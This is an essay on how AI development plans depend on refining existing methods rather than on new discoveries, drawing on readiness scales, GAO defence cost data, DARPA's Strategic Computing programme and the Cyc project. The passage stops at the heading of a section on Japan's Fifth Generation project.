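# Planning AI development around existing methods

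## Plans built on existing methods and plans that need a discovery

Plans for developing artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much their makers expect to invent. Some planners start from a technique that already works in some form and propose to reach their goal by enlarging it, refining it or combining it with others. Others set a goal that no known technique will reach, so somebody has to discover a new principle first. The first kind of plan is easier to budget and schedule. An organisation that has already run a small version of a machine can at least roughly estimate what a larger one will cost and how long it will take to build, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate when a researcher will have a new idea.

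An *existing method* is a technique that already works in some form and that a plan proposes to enlarge, combine or refine. A *discovery*, which many writers call a "breakthrough", is a new principle or technique that a plan needs but that nobody yet knows how to produce. Anyone who plans around existing methods makes a *sufficiency assumption*, which is that developing these methods further will be enough to reach the plan's goal. The assumption is easy to overlook because a team can meet every milestone, such as building a larger machine that works as designed, and still not reach the goal.

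In an *engineering programme*, managers can specify the goal and main steps at the start because people already understand the principles. The Apollo Moon landings are the usual example. In a *research programme*, the later steps depend on what the earlier steps find out, so a schedule made at the start is partly a guess about results. A programme that builds on existing methods, even with routine construction, is still research if nobody can tell what results a method will produce at a larger scale until someone tries it.

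### The methods that current AI plans start from

Most AI plans of the 2020s build on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function composed of many simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a transformed result. The network's adjustable numbers, mostly these weights, are its parameters, and a large network has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network's outputs on example data come closer to the desired ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary network, doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of data roughly quadruples training compute.

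Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It is a network design that computes how much each element of a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, draws on the other elements. Developers usually train such a network in stages. In pretraining, it learns a general task, typically predicting the next word of a text, from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, it produces actions or answers that receive numerical scores, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

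Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term *prosaic AGI* in 2016 for AGI that people build without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence. Its builders would still learn which network design works, how to train it, and which of several known approaches works best. Christiano presented prosaic AGI as a possibility serious enough to prepare for, and a lot of later safety work starts from that premise.

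A plan to build prosaic AGI makes the sufficiency assumption in its most ambitious form. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a forum post about safety methods for such systems, says that the sort of methods in use today might be enough for human-level AGI within about two decades. The comments on the post show how hard it is to say which methods count as today's. One reader thought that AGI would need progress in unsupervised learning (learning from data that people have not labelled) and was unsure whether that counted as prosaic. The post's author replied that the word covered basically all current methods, including unsupervised learning. That reply settles the question for unsupervised learning as it stood, but not for the progress the reader had in mind, which could turn out to be a series of small refinements or something nobody had thought of. If planners label every improvement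 a refinement after the fact, they will never find that a plan needed a discovery.

Another participant in the same discussion remarked that the proponents of some safety proposals are betting that language modelling alone is sufficient, but seldom say so explicitly. This assumption is narrower than the one about AGI and easier to test. Most plans depend on several such assumptions, one for each thing that a particular method has to do.

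### Degrees of readiness

Many methods fall somewhere between a finished technique and a missing principle. A method may already work at the scale the plan requires, so that the remaining work is mostly production and cost. It may work only at small scale, and then the planner needs some reason to think the larger version will behave like the smaller one. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of smaller systems, are one attempt to provide that reason. A method may also work alone but not in combination with others. Or it may exist only as a principle, when people know that something is possible but not how to make it. A plan that depends on a method of this last kind is already close to needing a discovery.

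The US missile defence system of the mid-2000s is a good example of a system whose parts worked alone. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), an annual review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, described ten elements that had to work together. One of them, the ship-based Aegis system, was to provide long-range tracking for ground-based interceptors. Aegis had passed several tests of its own, but the Department of Defense had never tried it with the ground-based system in an end-to-end flight test. The plan didn't depend on new physics, but nobody had evidence that the combination worked.

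Engineers have a standard scale for recording such differences. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived it in 1974 with seven levels. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and adopted the present nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 1 as basic principles observed and reported, and requires a peer-reviewed publication to move past it. At level 2 someone has identified a practical application, but it is speculative and has no experimental proof. Levels 3 and 4 cover proof of concept and laboratory tests. By level 5 engineers have tested a component in conditions like those it will face, and by level 6 they have tested a prototype of the system or a major part of it. Level 7 requires a prototype in the real operating environment, which for NASA is space. At level 8 the complete system has passed its qualification tests, and at level 9 it has flown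 successful missions.

KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide for British companies, says the scale is most useful when a complex project has to combine several partly developed technologies. Many AI plans fit this description, but the scale is somewhat less useful for them. It measures the evidence for a technology so far, not how hard the next level will be to reach. Moving from level 2 to level 3 might take a month, or it might never happen. A rating also applies only to a particular use in a particular environment. A language model that thousands of offices rely on to draft letters is at the top of the scale for that purpose but may be near the bottom for running a laboratory. For AGI, it is unclear what the "real operating environment" would be.

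From 1998, the semiconductor industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly produced a roadmap of what chips would require in each coming year. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003) ran to 2018. The requirements were numerical. In one table that the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng reproduced on his slides, overlay accuracy (how closely one layer of a chip must line up with the next) had to tighten from 65 nanometres in 1999 to 15 in 2014. The editors coloured each entry according to whether anyone knew how to meet it. In the 1999 edition, as the trade publication Semiconductor Digest described it, white boxes meant "solutions exist", yellow "solutions being pursued" and red "no known solutions".

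By the 2001 edition, the ITRS wording for red had weakened to "Manufacturable solutions are not known", which also covers a technique that works on a laboratory bench but that nobody can yet use in a factory. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) explained the industry's nickname for such an entry, a "red brick", in two ways, as a requirement with no known solution and as one that takes billions of dollars of research and development. Money and patience can be enough for the second kind, while the first may need an idea that money does not reliably produce. A red box alone did not show which kind it marked.

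Most of the red in the 2001 edition began within five years, so an industry with thirty years of steady shrinkage behind it was publishing near-term schedules that included steps it did not know how to manufacture. Traditional scaling meant making the same transistor smaller, while "equivalent scaling" meant using new or better materials to get the electrical improvement once shrinking stopped delivering it. The 2003 edition also surveyed devices to replace the standard transistor technology altogether, and its foreword described a technological revolution toward the end of the following decade. A single trend line can run through all of these, and a reader who sees only the line can't tell which parts relied on refining existing methods and which relied on inventions that people hoped for.

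### What happens when programmes start early

The best-known figures on the effects of starting development before the methods are ready come from weapons programmes. In its 2007 review, GAO assessed 62 programmes worth over $950 billion and checked whether each programme's critical technologies were all mature when development began. It counted a technology as mature if it had been demonstrated in a realistic environment, which corresponds to level 7. Only 16 percent of programmes met this standard. GAO then compared later cost and schedule estimates with the first full estimates.

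| Average change from the first full estimate | Mature technologies at the start | Immature technologies at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development cost, weighted by programme cost | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Research and development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by programme cost | under +1% | +30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Schedule | under 1 month late | over 20 months late |

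The gap in development cost is large whether expensive programmes count for more or every programme counts the same. The gap in unit cost is about 30 percentage points by the first method and 10 by the second, so a few very large projects must account for much of it. The mature group was also small, at about ten programmes at most (16 percent of 62). But the pattern held in more than one year, since GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* for 2006, which covered 52 programmes, had put the growth for those starting with immature technology at 34.9 percent. Programmes that met the Department of Defense's own, lower standard, which required only a demonstration in a "relevant" environment, fell between the two extremes, with development costs growing by about 8.4 percent.

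None of this establishes that mature technology caused the better results, because technologies aren't assigned to weapons programmes at random. A programme with modest aims can use parts that already work, and it will probably also finish near its budget because its aims are modest. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) cites the F-15EX fighter as a programme that began with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so we can't tell from this example how much of its success came from mature technology and how much from modest aims. Careful management could also explain the better results, since managers who insist on testing first may also write honest estimates.

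GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) reports what it called an exploratory statistical analysis of eight recommended practices in 17 programmes, up from 15 the year before. Three practices were associated with significantly lower growth in cost and schedule, including proving the critical technologies in a relevant environment before development. Proving them in a *realistic* environment, the stricter test that GAO favours, was not among the three. Because the analysis covered eight practices and so few programmes, that result may mean little, and so may the positive findings. In 2022 GAO described the link between early knowledge and better outcomes as "a correlation", which seems accurate.

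Still, GAO gave a plausible explanation in 2007. Designers who do not yet have a working technology cannot be sure that their design leaves enough room for it, and the problem then carries into later stages. Mature technology does not rule out later problems. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier, had mature technologies and a stable design, but tests before production found reliability failures, and the programme had to delay production and rework the vehicle.

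The table measures cost growth, the difference between a programme's estimate and its later cost. A programme can show little growth because it was cheap to build or because its estimate was realistic. A realistic estimate is very valuable to someone judging a plan. If estimates for programmes using immature methods tend to be a third too low, a planner can raise them without knowing why they are low. GAO listed this as one option for decision makers, along with accepting the status quo and demanding more knowledge before approval. The comparison doesn't establish whether waiting for technologies to mature would itself reduce a programme's cost.

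Defence planners have mostly kept starting programmes before the technologies are mature. According to GAO's 2026 assessment, 18 of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, some at technology readiness level 3 or 4, even though the route should take only five years. Eleven programmes entered without identifying their critical technologies, meaning the new ones on which the system depends. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme identified its critical technologies seven years after joining the route, and several of them were immature.

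## Judging which methods are ready: DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Over the decade it spent about $1 billion on the programme, beyond its ordinary computer research. The spending was based on the belief of Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were all "ripe", meaning that years of research had brought them to the point where more money would turn them into working technology.

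Roland and Shiman (2002) give the fullest history of the programme in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned the book but never gave them complete access to the records, and it withdrew its support before they had finished. They still found the successive drafts of the plan, which show how, over thirteen months, a proposal for open-ended research became a schedule.

### Lewis and Clark against Apollo

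Kahn wanted to fund the three fields on their merits. He was sure military uses would follow, but he refused to say which uses or when, because he thought nobody could know. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition across the American West. The two explorers could not have described their discoveries before they left, and they would have had no reason to go if they could.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the programme's funding from Congress. He wanted named military products with target dates, and milestones that anyone could use to check progress. Kahn and his colleagues thought of this as the NASA style. It had suited Apollo, which applied known capabilities to a new problem, but they didn't think machine intelligence was that kind of problem.

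Kahn and Cooper could each see a weakness in the other's approach. Kahn's let researchers change course whenever they learned something, so a funder couldn't easily tell a slow success from a failure. Roland and Shiman ask how anyone following it would know when to abandon a path. Cooper's dates gave a funder something to check, but they forced engineers to design a product before the technology for it existed. Engineers would build with what was already on sale if they couldn't count on the new technology arriving on time, and any technology they could count on probably wasn't very ambitious.

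### From a research proposal to a schedule

Kahn's first draft, written in September 1982, proposed six years of work for $648 million to $730 million. He sorted the AI capabilities he wanted into three groups by how ready they were, so that DARPA could start with the most ready and add the next group about a year later. The first group included programs that let people question a computer in ordinary English. The second had speech understanding and tools for building expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists). The third had image understanding, planning aids and methods of acquiring knowledge. He thought only one or two military applications would get far within the six years.

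By May 1983 Kahn had conceded a good deal. He now described the work as "an engineering development program" and named three military products. Signal processors, which then managed 10 to 50 million operations a second, were to reach a billion in 1986 and a trillion in 1990. He also set targets for AI, such as recognising 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a cockpit, but gave no dates for them. In a July version, the planners admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

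Kahn went into hospital that September, and Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox's research centre, oversee another rewrite. When Kahn returned, he agreed to provide the timelines on condition that the document named no author. He collected the forecasts from specialists around the country, whom DARPA had asked to be ambitious but realistic.

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), starts with three applications: an Autonomous Land Vehicle for the army, a Pilot's Associate to advise fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the navy. The vehicle would need machine vision, which would need faster computers, which would need better chips. DARPA set the timelines so that each technology would be ready when the one that depended on it required it. Cooper wanted a plan he could sell, and Roland and Shiman give no sign that new laboratory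 results prompted any of the changes to the plan.

The planners saw that a method might behave differently at a larger size. DARPA chose the applications partly to test the technology at a realistic scale and guard against "unexpected quantitative changes" between laboratory models and real systems. It also set budgets for only the first three years, $295 million of an estimated $600 million over five, and made the rest depend on progress. These precautions were sensible, but they would expose a scaling failure only after engineers had designed the applications around the method.

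DARPA's milestones for the vehicle began as a forecast and became targets meant to motivate researchers. Clint Kelly, who organised the vehicle programme, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and, as he later recalled, added about twenty percent. The researchers objected, and they settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still considered too hard. Kelly thought demanding targets would speed up the research, and perhaps they did. But other teams were timing their own work by the schedule, and a target chosen to motivate people is a poor estimate of when they will finish.

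### The labour behind 30,000 rules

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules that programmers obtain by interviewing specialists, and the inference engine applies those rules to a particular case. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built what many regard as the first such system, DENDRAL, which identified molecules from laboratory measurements.

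There was good evidence for the method by the early 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used an expert system called XCON to work out how to configure machines for its customers, and by the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. For that one job, XCON would have ranked at the top of NASA's readiness scale. But DARPA wanted ready-made, general-purpose software that a programmer could load with knowledge of some field and put to work, and nobody had built that.

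The programme also wanted much larger systems. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and the naval system about 20,000. The broader goal was 30,000 rules applied at 12,000 a second, which was 15 times as many rules as existing systems had and at least 120 times their speed. Faster computers could provide most of the extra speed, but people would have to write the extra rules.

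Roland and Shiman report that writing the 475 rules of MYCIN, a Stanford system for medical diagnosis, took 20 person-years in the early 1970s, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, writing 30,000 rules for one system would take about 1,260 person-years, which is more than twelve years of work for a hundred people.

The calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast. MYCIN's builders worked out the method as they went, and they later removed its medical knowledge to leave a reusable inference engine, so the next team didn't have to write one. At MYCIN's rate, even the 2,000-rule systems of 1983 would have taken 84 person-years each, which suggests that builders had already become faster. If they had become ten times faster, 30,000 rules would take about 126 person-years, which a large programme could staff. But a reusable engine contains no rules. To get the rest of the improvement,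 somebody had to find a much quicker way of getting knowledge out of specialists and into a program, so the plan to do more with an existing method also depended on one that didn't yet exist. Kahn had placed knowledge acquisition among the least ripe capabilities on his first list.

### Why faster computers did not help

Feigenbaum's main finding, which he called the knowledge principle, was that a system's success depends on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge in it, so a faster machine running the same rules would only reach the same conclusions sooner. Many people in the field instead blamed the limits of expert systems on slow machines. Feigenbaum had started DENDRAL on a computer that did at most about 100,000 arithmetic operations a second, and DARPA was now promising a billion.

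Adding rules also caused problems, because a new rule can interfere with old ones. A system with 2,000 rules has about 2 million possible pairs, and one with 30,000 has about 450 million. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but the programmers have to know which ones do. Frederick Hayes-Roth, whose company built expert-system tools for DARPA, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory for organising knowledge so that a system could grow and its behaviour remain understandable.

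Search was another obstacle. The number of possible plans a program has to consider multiplies with each step. With ten options at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. AI researchers had run into this in the 1960s, when programs that moved coloured blocks around a table could not be scaled up to run a freight yard. DARPA was paying for parallel machines, which use many processors at once, but Kahn had also warned in his May 1983 draft that the reasoning in AI programs was hard to divide among processors because the way to divide it emerged only as the program ran. Ordinary numerical work was much easier to divide.

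In *ARPA and SCI* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that computers later became far more powerful than DARPA had promised, yet 1980s-style expert systems still had no use for the extra power. He contrasts them with deep learning's neural networks, which do improve with more computing power and data. This evidence is stronger than any from within the programme, because neither slow hardware nor DARPA's management was still a factor. It doesn't show which of the several obstacles mattered most.

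DARPA paid two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the general-purpose tools. Each had to combine in one program many features that researchers had previously built only separately. Teknowledge delivered its tool, ABE, late. Engineers used it to model the Pilot's Associate and a naval planning system, but the company could not produce a version that would run on the applications themselves. After IntelliCorp's lead researcher left in 1987, researchers there each solved their own part of the problem, and nobody combined the parts.

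Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office that year, had already argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks. He thought no one in AI had yet demonstrated a general principle by which a system could organise itself. If he was right, the general-purpose tool needed a discovery that better engineering of the existing systems would not have produced. He let the two contracts run down and refused to extend them.

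### What each part achieved

The other parts of the programme fared very differently. The table compares some early targets with the results Roland and Shiman report.

| Part | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992 | 2 to 10 billion sustained on large problems by 1988 |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Achieved by the end of the programme, with moderate noise and a speaker under low stress |
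| Expert systems | 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, in general-purpose software | No general-purpose tool; by 1987 the stated aim was 10,000 rules or more |
| Land vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Up to 20 km/h on a road in 1987 |

The computing result came from the second version of the Connection Machine, which divided its work among 65,536 simple processors. DARPA had backed several such designs at once, some intended for AI programs. By 1987 Stephen Squires, who ran this part of the programme, had realised that many of the machines were also well suited to numerical work, and DARPA encouraged the builders to adapt them. The hardware succeeded partly because it could be used for this numerical work.

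Speech recognition is the most awkward case for the claim that funders can tell when a field is ready, because a judgement made in 1976 would have been wrong within a decade. DARPA withdrew its support that year because progress seemed too slow. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than people had believed. In the 1980s, developers combined two statistical techniques: hidden Markov models, which estimated which speech sounds a signal was likely to contain, and counts of which words tend to occur together, which helped to choose between words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write". Carnegie Mellon's system went from 250 words in January 1986 to 1,000 in 1987, with 95 percent accuracy, though it then took ten times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it.

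Even this success was narrower than the applications required. Kahn's target for noisy, stressful conditions like those in a fighter cockpit was a vocabulary of 500 words, but the system that Texas Instruments installed in F-16s for pilots to test had only 200.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle, by contrast, did well at its public demonstrations, but the technology behind it fell far short. In May 1985 the vehicle, a large box on eight wheels built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta, followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. The rules allowed it to drive blind for a quarter of the distance. In the summer of 1987 it drove itself across open country, past gullies and bushes, on a route it had planned from a digital map. That November it reached 20 km/h on a road, as the schedule required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

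The engineers had found that seeing a road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt tracked in by other vehicles, and patches of new asphalt confused the vision system, and its performance changed from day to day with the light. The University of Maryland supplied one road-following program after another. The first worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed outdoors. The second assumed that the road was perfectly flat. A third coped with hills but not with curves, and a fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster machines might have made the fourth program usable, but the engineers would still have lacked one method that worked in all these conditions. As late as 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon reaffirmed that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

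The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site to review the programme. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones on the panel's advice and cancelled the vehicle the following April. The first phase had cost over $13 million. Cooper had wanted milestones so that outsiders could see whether the work was on course, but in this case the demonstration succeeded while the work was off course, and it took people who knew the field to recognise the problem.

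Carnegie Mellon kept working on robot vehicles, and one it built in the 1990s used neural networks to drive at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted this technique. The planners had therefore misjudged readiness both by overrating the vision methods they chose and by passing over one that later did better. Passing over neural networks was not an obvious error, however. Branwen repeats an explanation by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that in the 1980s computers and training datasets were both thousands of times too small for the technique and some of its details were wrong.

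The planning systems did better than their place on Kahn's list would suggest. FRESH, an expert system that tracked the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships and helped assign them, did in 90 minutes what normally took the staff 15 hours. Its developers tested early versions on live data in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters and revised them as naval officers used them. Like XCON, FRESH worked within one well-defined subject.

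DART, a logistics planner, became the programme's most famous success. *ARPA and SCI* cites Roland and Shiman as saying that it saved the Department of Defense more during the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within months. Reis was hardly neutral, and Branwen points out that such savings could be due as much to wasteful military planning as to AI. But even if only Roland and Shiman's smaller claim is right, the programme may have paid for itself without coming close to its goal.

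### When every part has to work

DARPA intended the parts to work together, so each failure did more harm. The Pilot's Associate was to contain five cooperating expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all five worked would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Ninety percent is generous for research. If four parts had a 90 percent chance and the fifth had 30 percent, the chance of a complete system would be about 20 percent. Perfecting the other four would raise it only to 30 percent.

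The chances would not be independent, because all five systems relied on similar software. That makes them more likely to succeed together, so the chance of complete success would be higher than the product of their separate chances. It also makes several of them more likely to fail at once, as could have happened if a shared general-purpose tool didn't work.

The naval command-centre project also had five expert systems, but FRESH was useful before work on most of the others had begun. If five systems are useful separately and each has a 90 percent chance of working, a planner can expect four or five to work and can use whichever ones do. The land vehicle, at the other extreme, needed vision, route planning and a powerful computer small enough for it to carry, and without reliable vision the rest were of little use.

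A funder can improve the odds by paying several teams to attempt the same part. If two independent attempts each have a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99 percent. With two such attempts at each of five parts, the chance that all five parts work is about 95 percent. DARPA did back several teams in this way, but Roland and Shiman found that it made integration harder, because teams pursuing different approaches used different hardware, languages and standards. Carnegie Mellon, which was meant to combine a dozen contractors' work on vision, eventually decided it was easier to write what it needed itself.

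### Management or technology

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its managers never connected the parts. They have plenty of evidence. DARPA hired the vehicle's builder in August 1984 but gave some of the vision researchers their contracts a year or more later, after the first demonstration. By the end of 1985 Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left. A plan for transferring research results into the applications circulated as a draft but never took formal effect. Budget cuts in 1986 then slowed the purchase of new computers.

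Branwen thinks all this made little difference. In his view, the robots and general-purpose expert systems failed because they were too hard or because the computers of the time were too weak, and reorganising offices would not have changed that. Speech recognition and vision support his view to some extent, since the same agency funded both through the same years of turmoil and got opposite results. The budget cuts also match the pattern of failure poorly, since DARPA cut architectures hardest and that part of the programme did best. Between January and August 1986 the architectures budget fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered the next year.

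Management seems to have mattered more where the technology was good enough. The navy wanted FRESH, and naval officers helped to shape it. The army took little interest in the land vehicle, and one officer objected that a vehicle so large, slow and white would be an easy target. A better-run vehicle project could have tried riskier vision software and learned more for its $13 million, but it would still have had no reliable method for finding a road.

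The historians come close to agreeing with Branwen by the end of their book. In a passage that *ARPA and SCI* quotes, they write that "the program went where the technology allowed" and judge Kahn's view of applications more realistic than Cooper's. Some of the relevant facts were available in 1983. Feigenbaum had identified knowledge as the scarce ingredient, and anyone could have done the calculation for MYCIN. Kahn had put image understanding in his last group, to start after the others, but the final plan made it the main requirement of an application that began immediately. His ranking was far from perfect, since planning aids were in the same group and did well. But he had ranked the capabilities separately, while the plan DARPA published treated AI as a single layer that would be ready on schedule.

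## Estimating the work left: Cyc, the Fifth Generation and brain simulation

The planners of Strategic Computing hoped somebody would find a quick way to get knowledge into expert systems. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted there was one. In 1984 he moved to a Texas research consortium run by American computer companies and started Cyc, a project to write down the world's common-sense knowledge by hand. He expected this to take about a decade.

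The companies had formed the consortium partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make computers reason by performing logical deductions much faster. In the 2000s, researchers in Switzerland and Britain proposed simulating the brain in enough detail that nobody would need a theory of how it thinks. The planners in all three cases believed they already had the principle and tried to estimate how much work was left.

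### Cyc: common sense by hand

Lenat's confidence came from two programs that had disappointed him. AM, which he wrote in the 1970s, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also create new rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament for designing fleets in a space-war game, though he gave himself 60 percent of the credit. It too eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that such programs stopped learning because they had too little knowledge of the world, whereas people can always draw an analogy with something else they know.

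Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained how they would supply the missing knowledge. They took articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and turned each into a "frame", a record with named slots. Their first article was about coke, the fuel that remains after heating coal without air. In simplified form, the frame looked like this:

| Slot | Value for coke |
|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Solid fuel |
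| Colour | Gray |
| Main ingredient | Carbon |
| Hardness | High |
| Used as input to | Smelting |
| Left over from | Coking |

The hardness slot soon caused trouble, because coke is hard for a fuel but soft compared with steel. They replaced it with a slot that recorded what coke was being compared with. Then they added what the encyclopedia's writer had assumed every reader knew, such as the fact that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke.

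The AI pioneer John McCarthy suggested a pair of sentences that illustrate the purpose of this work: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers know at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though this isn't stated. A program can infer it from a few general statements. People react to an event only if they are aware of it, and to be aware of it they must be alive and witness it or hear of it. Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death, so he was alive after it. To explain why anyone would have told Wellington, the team had to add that news of famous people travels widely, and then why people like to pass on news, which eventually led them to draw a chart of human goals.

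Lenat and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had for years understood enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it, "but no one has sat down and done it." They called this view both humble and brash. They also thought the knowledge had to be encoded by hand, because the programs of the day could extract almost nothing from ordinary text.

The researchers estimated that by 1988 they would encode about 400 articles themselves, one for each type of article they had identified. Then 10 to 50 less specialised workers would add the other 30,000 or so by 1993, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and changing the details. Most articles were a paragraph long, so at a paragraph per person per day and about 200 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years.

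That arithmetic works only if the second stage is routine. In autumn 1985 a typical new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the number would fall to about one for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would add only 3,000 common-sense entries. If each article continued to need two dozen, they would add 720,000, and each of those entries could need explanations of its own. Biographical accounts say that by 1986 Lenat had raised his estimate for Cyc to at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

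The team did say what would count as failure. If the common-sense entries did not level off, the team would need new tools and perhaps a different way of organising the knowledge. If they could not represent one article of each type within a few years, it would be time to "rethink the entire project." But they were much more lenient about the most important test, whether Cyc made other AI programs work better. If it did not, they wrote, Cyc might simply be too small, and they might have to wait until it approached its final size. They could always use this excuse to justify continuing after a disappointing result.

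### Thirty million assertions

Around 1990 the team replaced its frames with a more expressive logical language and re-entered what it had written. It also started dividing knowledge into contexts, so that "Socrates is alive" could be true in 450 BC and false today. Lenat later said they had found and overcome about 150 technical obstacles by then. This was creditable engineering, but it means researchers in 1985 had not understood enough about representation to build the knowledge base without further research.

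The goal also changed as the team came to think that the encyclopedia's text mattered less than the knowledge a reader needs to understand it. Lenat compared entering this knowledge to priming a pump, because once Cyc had enough of it, the system would be able to read for itself and learn more without people typing it in.

| Forecast made in | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The encyclopedia encoded by 1993 | The team turned to unstated knowledge instead |
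| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, then learning mainly by reading | About 1 million axioms by 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with volunteers' help | About 24.5 million by 2017 |

The units in the table vary a little, but not enough to explain shortfalls this large. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that the first million axioms and about 100,000 concepts had taken a person-century of work, or about 10,000 axioms per person-year. *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, gives eventual totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or 15,000 rules per person-year. These rates are crude because the staff also did other work, such as building inference software and serving customers. Still, if each piece of knowledge had made the next much easier to add, the average should have risen a lot more over four decades. The cost per assertion did fall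 about sevenfold after 2015, but much of the new material by then was probably for particular customers, whose written business rules are easier to encode than common sense.

Cyc eventually took about thirteen times the labour estimated in 1985 for encoding the encyclopedia. If the 1986 figures are right, doubling them, as Lenat suggested, gives 2,000 person-years and 500,000 rules. The project used almost exactly that much labour and produced about 60 times as many rules, but Cyc still hadn't started learning on its own. This weakens the excuse that too little work went into it.

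In 1995 the project became a company, Cycorp. Lamont Wood's *The Cost of Common Sense* describes how it sold services to pay for research that most venture capitalists would have abandoned long before. The income supported Lenat and his 54 employees, but it didn't show that Cyc was getting closer to general intelligence, because customers were paying for answers to their own problems. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used Cyc to help researchers query records of heart operations. In 2016, when Cycorp began a larger commercial effort, Lenat called Cyc essentially done and said that most of what remained to be added was specialized knowledge.

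Outsiders have found Cyc hard to evaluate because Cycorp kept its inference software and most of its knowledge base private and never entered Cyc in the public tests that other AI researchers used. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that the company's secrecy made matters worse, leaving no evidence of general intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that at least showed the need for something beyond logic to represent the world, though he admits that he never managed to use it.

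Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that other approaches only looked intelligent. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models produce fluent answers without a reliable chain of reasoning, and that a system like Cyc could provide one. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anybody to replace language models with Cyc, but he says that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done." Somebody could accept that goal and still think that writing assertions by hand was a poor way to reach it.

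MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) also described common sense as a weakness of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The criticism was fair at the time, but language models trained on raw text have since learned to make everyday inferences like the one about Wellington, though they make mistakes that a Cyc-style proof would avoid. So Lenat was wrong that a machine needs a large hand-written foundation before it can learn much from reading. This doesn't show that a much larger Cyc would have failed to read, but it removes the strongest reason for building one.

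### The Fifth Generation: faster deduction

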